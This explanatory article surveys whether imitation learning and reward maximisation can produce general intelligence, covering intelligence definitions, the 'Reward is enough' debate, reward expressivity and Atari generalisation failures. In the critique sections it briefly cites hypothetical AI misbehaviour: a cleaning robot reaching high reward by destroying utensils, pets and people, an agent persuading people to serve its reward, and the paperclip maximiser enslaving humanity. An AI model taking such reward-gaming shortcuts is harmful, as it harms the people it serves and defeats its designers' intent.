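# Can imitation and score maximisation yield general intelligence?

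## What are imitation, score maximisation and general intelligence?

Imitation and score maximisation are the two main ways developers train AI systems to act. In imitation learning, a system learns to reproduce recorded behaviour, usually that of people or other programs. In score maximisation, technically called reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error to maximise a number, such as the points in a video game. Today's language models are usually trained in both ways. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, a stage called pretraining, and then reward them for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to achieve goals, or to acquire new skills efficiently, across a very wide range of situations. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of training can produce it, partly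 because they define it differently.

### The agent, the environment and the two objectives

Both methods can be described as an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. Someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up before the coins settle. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one.

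An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to pick an action given what it has observed. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, but with biased coins, a good policy is to keep count of the results and change the guess accordingly. A fixed rule can therefore adapt if it takes the whole history as its input.

In imitation learning the agent never sees the reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set the problem up as a collection of recorded runs, each a list of situations $x_t$ and of the actions $a_t$ that a demonstrator took in them. They call the demonstrator an expert but do not assume that it is any good. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, turns the whole thing into prediction: given the situation, guess what the demonstrator did next. A common measure of error, or loss, is

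$$L(\pi) = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid x_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action the demonstrator actually took. A policy that gave that action a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11 on that step. One that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Training adjusts the policy to bring the total down.

Pretraining uses the same formula with the names changed. A text is a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and the model learns by lowering

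$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

When imitation learning is applied to text generation, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text. Foster and colleagues list text generation as an application of imitation learning, alongside robotics and self-driving cars, and ran some of their experiments on it.

Score maximisation has no demonstrator. The quantity to push up is the expected sum of discounted rewards,

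$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after the $t$-th action, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that chance decides, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Legg and Hutter give a feel for the size of the effect. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead for about 0.004, so in effect the agent plans no more than about 20 steps ahead. The agent never learns which action would have been right. It only finds out how well the actions it tried turned out.

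### A maze with a detour

A maze has a single fork, at the entrance. The left corridor reaches the exit in ten moves and the right corridor in four, and neither lets a walker turn back. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The right corridor is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and the left $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. A demonstrator walks the maze a hundred times and goes left every time.

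The imitator's loss at the fork is lowest, at zero, when the policy always goes left. A policy that always went right would have an infinite loss, because it would give probability zero to the left turn, which appears a hundred times in the demonstrations. Always taking the better route therefore gives the worst possible loss under the imitation objective, and another thousand demonstrations of the detour would not change that.

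The maximiser can do better, but only if it gets lucky or deliberately tries actions that look worse. Suppose its first run goes left. It then has an estimate of 0.39 for the left corridor and nothing for the right. If it always takes the action that looks best so far, it will keep taking the detour for ever, as the imitator does. Suppose instead that it acts at random on one in ten visits to the fork. It then enters the right corridor about once in twenty visits, finds the exit after four moves, revises its estimate for that corridor to 0.73 and switches to it. The chance that it hasn't tried the right corridor after a hundred visits is below 1%.

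Maximisation is not always the better method. With forty forks in a row and one correct turn at each, a random walker gets through about once in a trillion tries, whereas an imitator with a few recordings of a successful run gets through on its first try. Foster and colleagues give this as a main reason for the popularity of imitation. It removes the need to explore, and for many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, showing the behaviour is easier than writing down a reward for it. The demonstrator may also have taken the detour for a reason that the reward leaves out. If the floor of the short corridor is wet, for example, the maximiser will walk across it anyway.

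Imitation is also less reliable away from the demonstrator's path. In a bigger maze, one slip can put the imitator in a corridor that no recording covers, where it is more likely to slip again. Earlier theory suggested that the resulting shortfall in performance could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster and colleagues proved that with the logarithmic loss above, the shortfall can still grow but need only do so in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation and that one rule covers every step.

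### Three accounts of general intelligence

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gave the loosest definition in common use. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and good tools. McCarthy thought that people, many animals and some machines have different kinds and degrees of intelligence, and that whether a given machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question. He also admitted that nobody yet had a solid definition that didn't rely on comparison with humans. His definition gives no way to combine success at different goals, and it leaves open how much the method matters. The method clearly mattered to McCarthy, who complained that chess programs reached grandmaster level by substituting large amounts of computation for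 understanding. He compared competitions between these programs to geneticists breeding fruit flies for racing.

Legg and Hutter wanted a number. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and others, condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned each part of that phrase into mathematics:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

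Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is an environment, whose rewards define the agent's goal. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$. The cap on total reward lets Legg and Hutter drop the discount factor $\gamma$, so the definition does not depend on a choice of its value. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20.

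The weights are meant to reward a preference for simple explanations. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58, but intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter agree. Under their weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average. They concede that the main drawback is that no program can compute $K$, so practical tests can only approximate $\Upsilon$. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the sum still works as a measure over a narrower class of environments, so one way to move towards a practical test is to shrink $E$.

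A less obvious difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the language, or strictly the universal Turing machine, in which it is written. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the machine alters $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. This is true, but the weights are powers of two, so a constant of 20 bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by about a million, which is enough to change the ranking of two agents. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as highly nontrivial, citing a 2015 paper that Hutter co-wrote.

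François Chollet, then at Google, rejected the idea that performance measures intelligence at all. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like, argued Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well we rightly infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with general abilities. The inference fails for a machine that came by its skill in some other way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly

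$$\text{expected value of} \quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

which he then multiplies by the value of the task and averages over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution to the test differs from what the system's starting knowledge and the simplest perfect solution to the training examples already supply. If memorising the training examples would do, the difficulty is zero and so is the contribution of the task. If one system needs ten times the priors and experience of another to reach the same skill, with everything else equal, it scores a tenth as much. These quantities also rest on the lengths of shortest programs,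 so in practice Chollet's measure needs approximating just as Legg and Hutter's does.

Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about scope. He thinks a single absolute scale for all possible minds is a mistake, because intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, and the only range we can sensibly assess is the human one. He considers people specialists too, since they are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but very bad at finding the longest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, warns that tests built on his account may be too narrow, measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Chollet's original test did consist of such puzzles, but its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses small unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) proposes counting how many actions a player needs.

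The three accounts can rank the same systems very differently. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, achieves one goal superbly, so it could be called somewhat intelligent on McCarthy's account, which allows for degrees of intelligence. Legg and Hutter give it a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others. They place it below a crude program that records which rewards followed which actions and usually picks the action with the best record. That program would achieve almost nothing in the world McCarthy had in mind, but it exploits simple regularities in almost any environment. On Chollet's account, Deep Blue scores close to zero because its engineers supplied nearly all of the solution and left little for it to learn.

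A system that has practised each of a thousand games for the equivalent of many human lifetimes, and plays them all at champion level, would be near the top of Legg and Hutter's scale if $E$ contains just those games. It may be near the bottom of Chollet's, because his measure has practice in the denominator. Legg and Hutter's sum gives some credit for learning fast, since rewards missed while learning are lost, but it deducts nothing for knowledge that a system starts with.

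Chollet separates the process that learns from the program it produces, and only the process can be intelligent in his sense. For a network that learned one game and then stopped changing, measuring intelligence therefore means judging the training procedure rather than the finished player. The distinction is less clear for a language model that picks up an unfamiliar task from instructions, because the trained model still does some learning.

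### Sufficient for what?

The question of whether imitation or score maximisation "can" yield general intelligence combines at least three questions, and people often answer one with evidence about another.

The most abstract question is whether an objective would suffice in principle, with unlimited data and computing power. On Legg and Hutter's account, score maximisation would suffice almost by construction, because their measure of intelligence is itself a weighted sum of expected rewards. The agent that maximises this measure is called AIXI. At each step it considers every computable environment, weighs each one by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. On Chollet's account, maximising the score shows much less about intelligence, because two learners can reach the same $J$ after very different amounts of practice.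 Whether imitation would suffice depends on the demonstrator. A perfect copy of a generally intelligent demonstrator would be as capable as the original, at least in the situations the recordings cover.

Whether an agent can maximise a score in practice is a separate question. Nobody can build AIXI, because $K$ is not computable, and Legg and Hutter add that even if it were, working out the expected rewards accurately would be practically impossible. The maze with forty forks has the same problem on a smaller scale. The correct route scores highest on $J$, but random search will not find it in any reasonable time. In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of score maximisation, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) separate the two questions. They offer a hypothesis about what maximising reward would require of an agent, and a separate conjecture about what agents of limited capacity could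 learn by trial and error.

We can also ask whether a particular trained system is already general. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a *Nature* commentary that some artificial systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If they are right, and if imitation and reward were all that went into those systems, then the two objectives suffice in practice and the other questions are settled too. A system's failure is much weaker evidence, because a maximiser that still takes the detour after a hundred runs may have the right objective but have explored too little.

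## Why might maximising one reward be enough?

Legg and Hutter's measure adds up an agent's rewards over every computable environment, so whatever maximises it is general by construction. Silver and colleagues made the more surprising claim that one reward in one environment could be enough, if the environment is as complicated as the natural world. Nobody would need to set perception, memory, language and planning as separate targets, because an agent could not collect much reward without them.

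### From hunger to general intelligence

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel. Suppose we treat everything it does as an effort to minimise hunger. To do that well in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, get hold of them, choose where to bury them and remember the places later. It also has to mislead other squirrels that might steal them. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering, but remembering helps it avoid hunger.

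Their other example is a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness, judged by a person who inspects the kitchen now and then. The robot has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. To do really well, it should also be able to predict messes by following conversations, and to persuade young children to make less mess.

Both examples assume that an agent can't reach the highest reward in its environment without some ability. If so, any behaviour that reaches that reward must include the ability, however the agent acquired the behaviour. Silver and colleagues add that a single goal explains why abilities exist, while separate targets do not. A researcher can train a system to tell crocodiles from logs, but that target doesn't explain why an animal needs the ability, which is to avoid being eaten. A single goal also removes the problem of fitting separately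 built abilities together.

They apply the same reasoning to general intelligence. They think one life in the natural world already contains the variety that other researchers create by testing agents in many environments. A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, and it may also get injured or live through a drought. Nobody divides its life into labelled tasks, so it has to apply what it learned in earlier situations to later ones. An early human might have needed to know about polar bears or lions, and about building with ice or mud, depending on whether they were born in the Arctic or Africa. No brain could hold the knowledge needed for every possible life, so each person has to learn what their own life requires. An artificial agent with a similarly varied stream of experience might need just as many subgoals, even if its only reward were for keeping its battery charged.

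The choice of reward might matter little. Suppose an agent gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it needs to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it should understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry stone to make new pebbles and perhaps set up a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues decline to say which environment would produce the most intelligent agent. They expect different environments to produce different forms of intelligence, much as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture.

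The claim would be trivially true if it allowed any reward, because a designer can produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes a reward that gives the agent +1 whenever it acts as the desired policy would, and −1 otherwise. This would produce fluent speech, but only if the designer already had a policy that spoke fluently. The hypothesis excludes such rewards. It is about rewards for things like food, cleanliness or pebbles, which are defined without reference to the abilities they are supposed to bring about.

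### The conjecture about learning

The hypothesis describes what a very good reward maximiser would be like, but not how to produce one. Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error in complex environments will in practice acquire these abilities. Their main reason is that no designer can foresee everything a long-lived agent will meet. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to get more reward should eventually acquire any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment.

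"Eventually" could be a very long time. *Reward is enough* gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and it acknowledges that someone could construct an environment in which learning fails, as it does for the random walker in the maze with forty forks. The paper does answer the worry that a single number carries too little information to learn from. An agent can also learn from everything it observes, including other agents' behaviour, and it can learn to predict its future reward. Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, gave chess as an example in an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). The reward in chess is zero until the game ends, but a player that has learned to estimate its chances gets useful feedback after every move.

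The hypothesis and the conjecture can fail separately. If a robot could keep a kitchen spotless without understanding language, the hypothesis would be wrong about language. If keeping it spotless does require language, but no trial-and-error learner would acquire language in a realistic amount of time, only the conjecture is wrong. The evidence available in 2021 was mostly about learning and came mostly from games, such as AlphaZero's mastery of Go and chess. "Reward is enough" acknowledges that these games are far narrower than the environments animals face.

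### Why not prediction or imitation?

Silver and colleagues also argue that the main alternatives would not be enough. They say prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no way to choose an action. For example, a person who knows for certain that it will rain still has to decide whether to go out.

This is right about predicting the weather but much less convincing about predicting people, because a system that predicts what a person would do next, as a pretrained language model does, can act by doing whatever it predicts.

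"Reward is enough" makes two arguments against imitation. Human data cannot be enough for an agent that must pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Even where human data is plentiful, an imitator may be limited to what people already do. The paper makes a similar point about learning from any fixed set of recordings. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, even a huge number of them, are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can try things its data leaves out and find out where it is wrong.

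"Reward is Enough" judges reward and imitation by different standards. For reward, it asks what the best possible maximiser could do, and leaves the difficulty of finding that maximiser to its conjecture. For imitation, it asks what a learner would pick up from realistic data. It would be fairer to compare an ideal maximiser with an ideal imitator, or realistic versions of both. The paper's point about non-human goals would still hold, since people may be bad at pursuing them.

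### Is it true by definition?

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objected, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, that the argument is circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures how well an agent achieves them, then saying that maximising reward produces intelligence is like saying that accumulating money produces wealth. Roitblat compared the argument to a Molière character's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

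Sutton more or less accepts the first half of this. In the AIhub interview he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the hypothesis also says that maximising ordinary rewards takes perception, memory, language and so on, which doesn't follow from any definition. Whether keeping a kitchen clean requires language is an empirical question. For example, a robot that cleaned fast enough might never need to predict a mess.

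In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) points out that the kitchen robot could take a worse shortcut and maximise cleanliness by destroying everything that makes a mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. Glukhov concludes that a human designer has to supply constraints, so much of the intelligence comes from the designer. The example also weakens the argument about abilities, since a robot with no children around has no reason to learn how to persuade them, although removing the family against its will would presumably require other abilities. In general, if a reward has an easy route to a high total, maximising it requires only the abilities that route requires.

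The charge of circularity is stronger for animals than for machines. We can't look up a squirrel's reward, so we guess it from the squirrel's behaviour and then use it to explain that same behaviour. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a related criticism of theories that place the reward inside the agent, which can explain observations but are hard to test. A machine's designer specifies the reward before training, so we can check afterwards which abilities appeared.

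Roitblat also objects that reward only selects among alternatives and cannot create them. His example is that a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The example is poor because Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so they would not expect the mouse to fly. And for an agent that acts by typing, the alternatives all exist already, since every program is some sequence of keystrokes. But with 50 keys there are about $10^{170}$ sequences of 100 keystrokes, and nearly all of them are useless, so Roitblat is right that something other than reward has to make the search manageable. He says human designers have so far done this by reducing each problem to a form that a computer can handle, whereas a general intelligence would have to do it for itself.

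Sutton would reply that this objection concerns the method. "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution," he told AIhub. That protects the hypothesis, but it also leaves anyone trying to build such an agent with very little guidance.

### Is it behaviourism again?

Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner tried to explain what animals and people do by their history of rewards and punishments. Glukhov thinks that *Reward is enough* revives the most radical version of this programme, with stimuli renamed as states and responses as actions. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison, and answered that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted internal states, but thought them secondary to the organism's history and genes. The passages he quotes from Skinner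 support him, so the appeal to internal state is a weak defence.

Sutton told AIhub that reinforcement learning researchers spend their time on what happens inside the agent, such as how it estimates its future reward and models the results of its actions. Skinner's followers avoided discussing these internal processes.

Noam Chomsky's criticism of Skinner's account of language, retold by TechTalks, shows what went wrong with behaviourism. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that some feature of the painting had previously gone together with a reward for saying that word. If the person had said "crooked" or "let's get some lunch" instead, Skinner would have assumed a different feature and a different reward. Because his account fits every remark equally well, it doesn't explain any of them.

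Skinner was trying to explain how people learn to speak. The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that speech be useful for getting reward. That could be true even if children learn grammar with hardly any rewards for it, since a person who never learned to speak might still end up with less food, safety and company. The history of behaviourism therefore counts mainly against the conjecture that trial and error driven by reward would produce language. Even on this point, Silver and colleagues are less extreme than their critics suggest. They accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and that such knowledge has to come from evolution or, in a machine, from its designers.

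### Can one number carry several goals?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that maximising reward might lead to intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. Animals need food, water, safety and company, and these needs conflict. Vamplew and colleagues would give an agent a separate reward for each objective and let it work out the trade-offs.

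Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a taxi can drive in three styles, scored for safety and speed: cautious (10, 0), reckless (0, 10) and balanced (4, 4). If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the balanced style always gets 4, while the better of the other two gets at least 5. So no choice of weights will make the taxi drive in the balanced style, although many passengers would prefer it.

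A single number doesn't have to be a weighted average, though. If the designer multiplies the two scores, the balanced style gets 16 and the others get 0. This works when someone scores the whole journey at the end. It is harder when the agent adds up rewards it receives every second, because a sum of products generally differs from a product of sums.

Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities. If safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties, and both can vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking. Probably few people have such priorities, since anyone who travels by taxi accepts a tiny risk to arrive sooner.

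Changing priorities are a more practical problem. Suppose a self-driving car has learned from a reward that fixes the relative importance of time, comfort, safety and fuel. If the price of fuel rises, its designers have to write a new reward and train the car again. A car with separate rewards could have learned several policies in advance and would only need to switch. The designers could instead have used profit as the reward and let the car observe the price of fuel, but this works only for changes they thought to make observable, and doesn't help if, for example, the owner becomes more nervous.

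Sutton argues that we always have to reconcile conflicting goals to make a choice. A person may want both a fancy car and a nice house, but has to decide how to spend the money. In the AIhub interview, he treats the car and the house as two strategies for getting the same reward. He holds this view tentatively, calling the idea of a single numerical reward his "null hypothesis" and granting that our rewards probably include the satisfaction of understanding the world.

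The biological evidence doesn't obviously fit a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues note that pain needs an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days, and that the value the brain assigns to food rises and falls with hunger. Dopamine, the best-known candidate for a universal reward signal, seems instead to mark the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. But Vamplew and colleagues also concede that evolution selects for reproductive success alone, and yet has produced animals with many separate drives. An artificial agent with a single external reward might likewise develop several internal ones. They object that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do so, and that building in separate rewards is more practical. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

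Steven Byrnes illustrates the engineering problem in *Reward Is Not Enough* with the design of a songbird's brain. The bird should learn to sing well, so the designer rewards it more the better it sings. The bird also has to decide how to divide its time between practising and foraging. A beginner sings badly, so practice brings it little reward, and it may go off to forage just when it needs practice most. A bird with perfect foresight would practise anyway, for the sake of later songs. A real learner might do better with separate rewards for separate decisions.

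Vamplew and colleagues also favour several rewards because they think this would be safer. They find the pebble collector strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up all the world's resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. If they are right, a single reward may be unsafe even if it is enough for general intelligence.

### Which goals can a reward express?

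Sutton has long defended a different claim, the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number. This is about goals, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that come from pursuing any one of them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains how the two are connected. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy said, and every goal amounts to maximising a reward, then anyone who fully solved reinforcement learning would have solved AI.

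The reward hypothesis is precise enough to study mathematically. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to convey a task to Bob, a learning agent, by choosing his rewards. She may use only Markov rewards, the kind used in most work in the field, which depend only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. Alice can specify her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible runs. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these three types of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

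Two rooms are enough to show why. Bob moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, whatever he does, and in each room he presses either a red or a blue button. Alice wants him to press one colour in the kitchen and the other colour in the hall, and she doesn't mind which is which. Let $k$ be the reward for a press in the kitchen and $h$ the reward for a press in the hall. If Bob starts in the kitchen, always presses colour $x$ there and always presses colour $y$ in the hall, his total discounted reward is

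$$V(x, y) = \frac{k(x) + \gamma\, h(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Alice needs both red–blue and blue–red to score higher than red–red and blue–blue. But whatever rewards she chooses,

$$V(\text{red}, \text{blue}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{red}) = V(\text{red}, \text{red}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{blue})$$

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same average score as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot both beat both of them. Abel and colleagues use a two-state task of this kind. They also give a more natural example, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction but may choose any of the four.

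Alice can solve her problem by giving Bob memory. If his observations include the last colour he pressed, she can give him a reward of 1 each time he presses a different one. Adding memory often works for other tasks too, though a task that depends on the distant past may need a lot of it.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward or shows that none exists. More importantly for generality, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. Alice may therefore need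 to know which environment Bob will be in before she can choose a reward that expresses the task.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals do have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and show that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

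- Any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is that they are equally good.
- Preferences don't run in circles.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already guarantee a number for every history, called its utility, and one could define the reward for each step as the change in utility. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence. It amounts to requiring that

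$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that can vary with the step. The first step can add a fixed amount and make everything later count for less, but it can never reverse the ranking of what follows. In the two rooms, pressing red in the kitchen makes blue the better choice in the hall, and pressing blue makes red better. Alice's goal breaks the fifth axiom.

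Some sensible-looking goals violate the other axioms. Suppose a taxi has to earn as much as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 50 and uses 10. Plan B earns 80 but uses 14, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose the taxi follows plan C, which earns 20 and uses 2, on half of all days. Mixed with C, plan A earns 35 and uses 6, and plan B earns 50 and uses 8. Both are now within the limit, so B is better. The mixing axiom forbids this reversal. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such limits do not always fit their notion of a goal. Others might conclude that this notion is too narrow, and the theorem doesn't show which conclusion is right. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar point about values that people find impossible to compare. Anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up on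 such goals or force a comparison.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markovian reward can express goals with several objectives, goals that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" goals, which concern what could happen as well as what does. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe an extension that can handle goals such as keeping a running total within a certain range.

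None of this weakens the reward-is-enough hypothesis much, because the hypothesis needs only some rewards that require general abilities to maximise. If collecting pebbles requires them, it doesn't matter that Alice can't express her button-pressing task as a reward. A proof that every goal can be expressed as a reward wouldn't have helped the hypothesis much either, because a goal may take little intelligence to pursue, as pressing alternate buttons does.

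### How rich is rich enough?

The hypothesis therefore depends mostly on the environment. McGill University course slides based on the paper by Silver and colleagues suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. According to the slides, the natural world is rich enough and some simulated worlds might be, but most environments used in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

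An independent measure of richness would help, because if we call an environment rich only when maximising reward in it takes general intelligence, the hypothesis is true by definition. The best independent test in the paper is probably the one about the Arctic and Africa, by which an environment is rich if an agent might need to know far more than it can store.

The natural world easily passes that test, yet most of its inhabitants are not generally intelligent. Glukhov points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. If the reward is reproduction, they have done extremely well without anything like a squirrel's perception or planning. One reply is that the body is part of the environment, so a plant and a squirrel in the same wood face different problems. But then richness depends on the body as well as the world, and it is harder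 to predict which combinations require general intelligence.

Squirrels also pose a difficulty for this argument. They have lived in the natural world for a very long time, constantly rewarded for reducing their hunger, and have never built a nut harvester. A harvester would presumably reduce their hunger further, so squirrels are far from the maximum reward. The argument about necessary abilities applies only to agents that get close to the maximum, and a learner can stop far short of it if the next improvement is too hard to find.

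A video game that always starts the same way and always responds in the same way to the same buttons may require even less. Some list of button presses gives the highest possible score, and a player who had memorised it could play with its eyes shut, so maximising reward in this game doesn't even require perception. Go has far more positions than any player could memorise, so a good player has to generalise from positions it has seen to positions it hasn't. But a player gets no reward in Go for understanding speech or learning the rules of another game, so the hypothesis predicts a Go champion that can do nothing else.

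## Do skills learned from a game score survive small changes to the game?

Researchers have found that small changes to Atari games often ruin the play of systems trained on the score. The changes were about as minor as turning the paddle red in Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. A person who has learned Breakout would hardly be affected by such a change. Researchers disagree about whether the failures come from the objective, the learning method or the games.

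### How the Atari system learned

In 2015 DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of them. It scored over 75% in more than half of the games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human player's level is 100%.

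DQN learns an estimate, $Q(s, a)$, of the total discounted reward that will follow if it presses button $a$ in situation $s$ and then plays as well as it can. After each press it receives a reward $r$ and sees a new situation $s'$, and it corrects the old estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

An action is worth the points it earns immediately plus the discounted value of the best next action. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each update corrects the estimate. The agent presses the button with the highest estimated value, but during training it sometimes presses one at random.

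The short corridor of the maze is four moves long. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and every estimate starting at zero, the first walk changes only the estimate for the last move, which becomes 1. The second walk raises the estimate for the move before it to 0.9, the third raises the one before that to 0.81, and the fourth raises the estimate at the fork to 0.73. This would be very slow in a game with thousands of moves. DQN therefore stores its experience and keeps training on samples of it, so that value can spread back along the corridor without another walk. DQN performed much worse when DeepMind switched off this "experience replay".

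Atari games have far too many possible screens for a table of estimates, so DQN uses a neural network that takes in the pixels and outputs one estimate per button. Training adjusts the network to shrink the error in the square brackets. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a separate network on each. In Chollet's terms, a fairly general learning process produced programs that were each specialised for one game.

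In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. The update only requires the network to rank the buttons correctly on the screens it encounters, which it could do without understanding balls and walls.

### Breakout with a moved paddle

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of what such networks had learned. The researchers, at the company Vicarious, trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and then tested it without further training on altered versions. One version raised the paddle a few pixels, another added a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third removed the bricks and had three balls to keep in the air. The ball moved by the same rules in every version. The researchers compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns causal rules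 and uses them to plan.

With the raised paddle, A3C averaged 0.6 points per game and the Schema Network 41.4. With the wall, A3C averaged 9.6 and the Schema Network 35.2. The Schema Network received a list of objects rather than raw pixels, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so Kansky and colleagues also trained a version of A3C whose input marked the bricks, ball, walls and paddle. This version scored 11.1 with the raised paddle, but with the wall it did slightly worse than the ordinary A3C.

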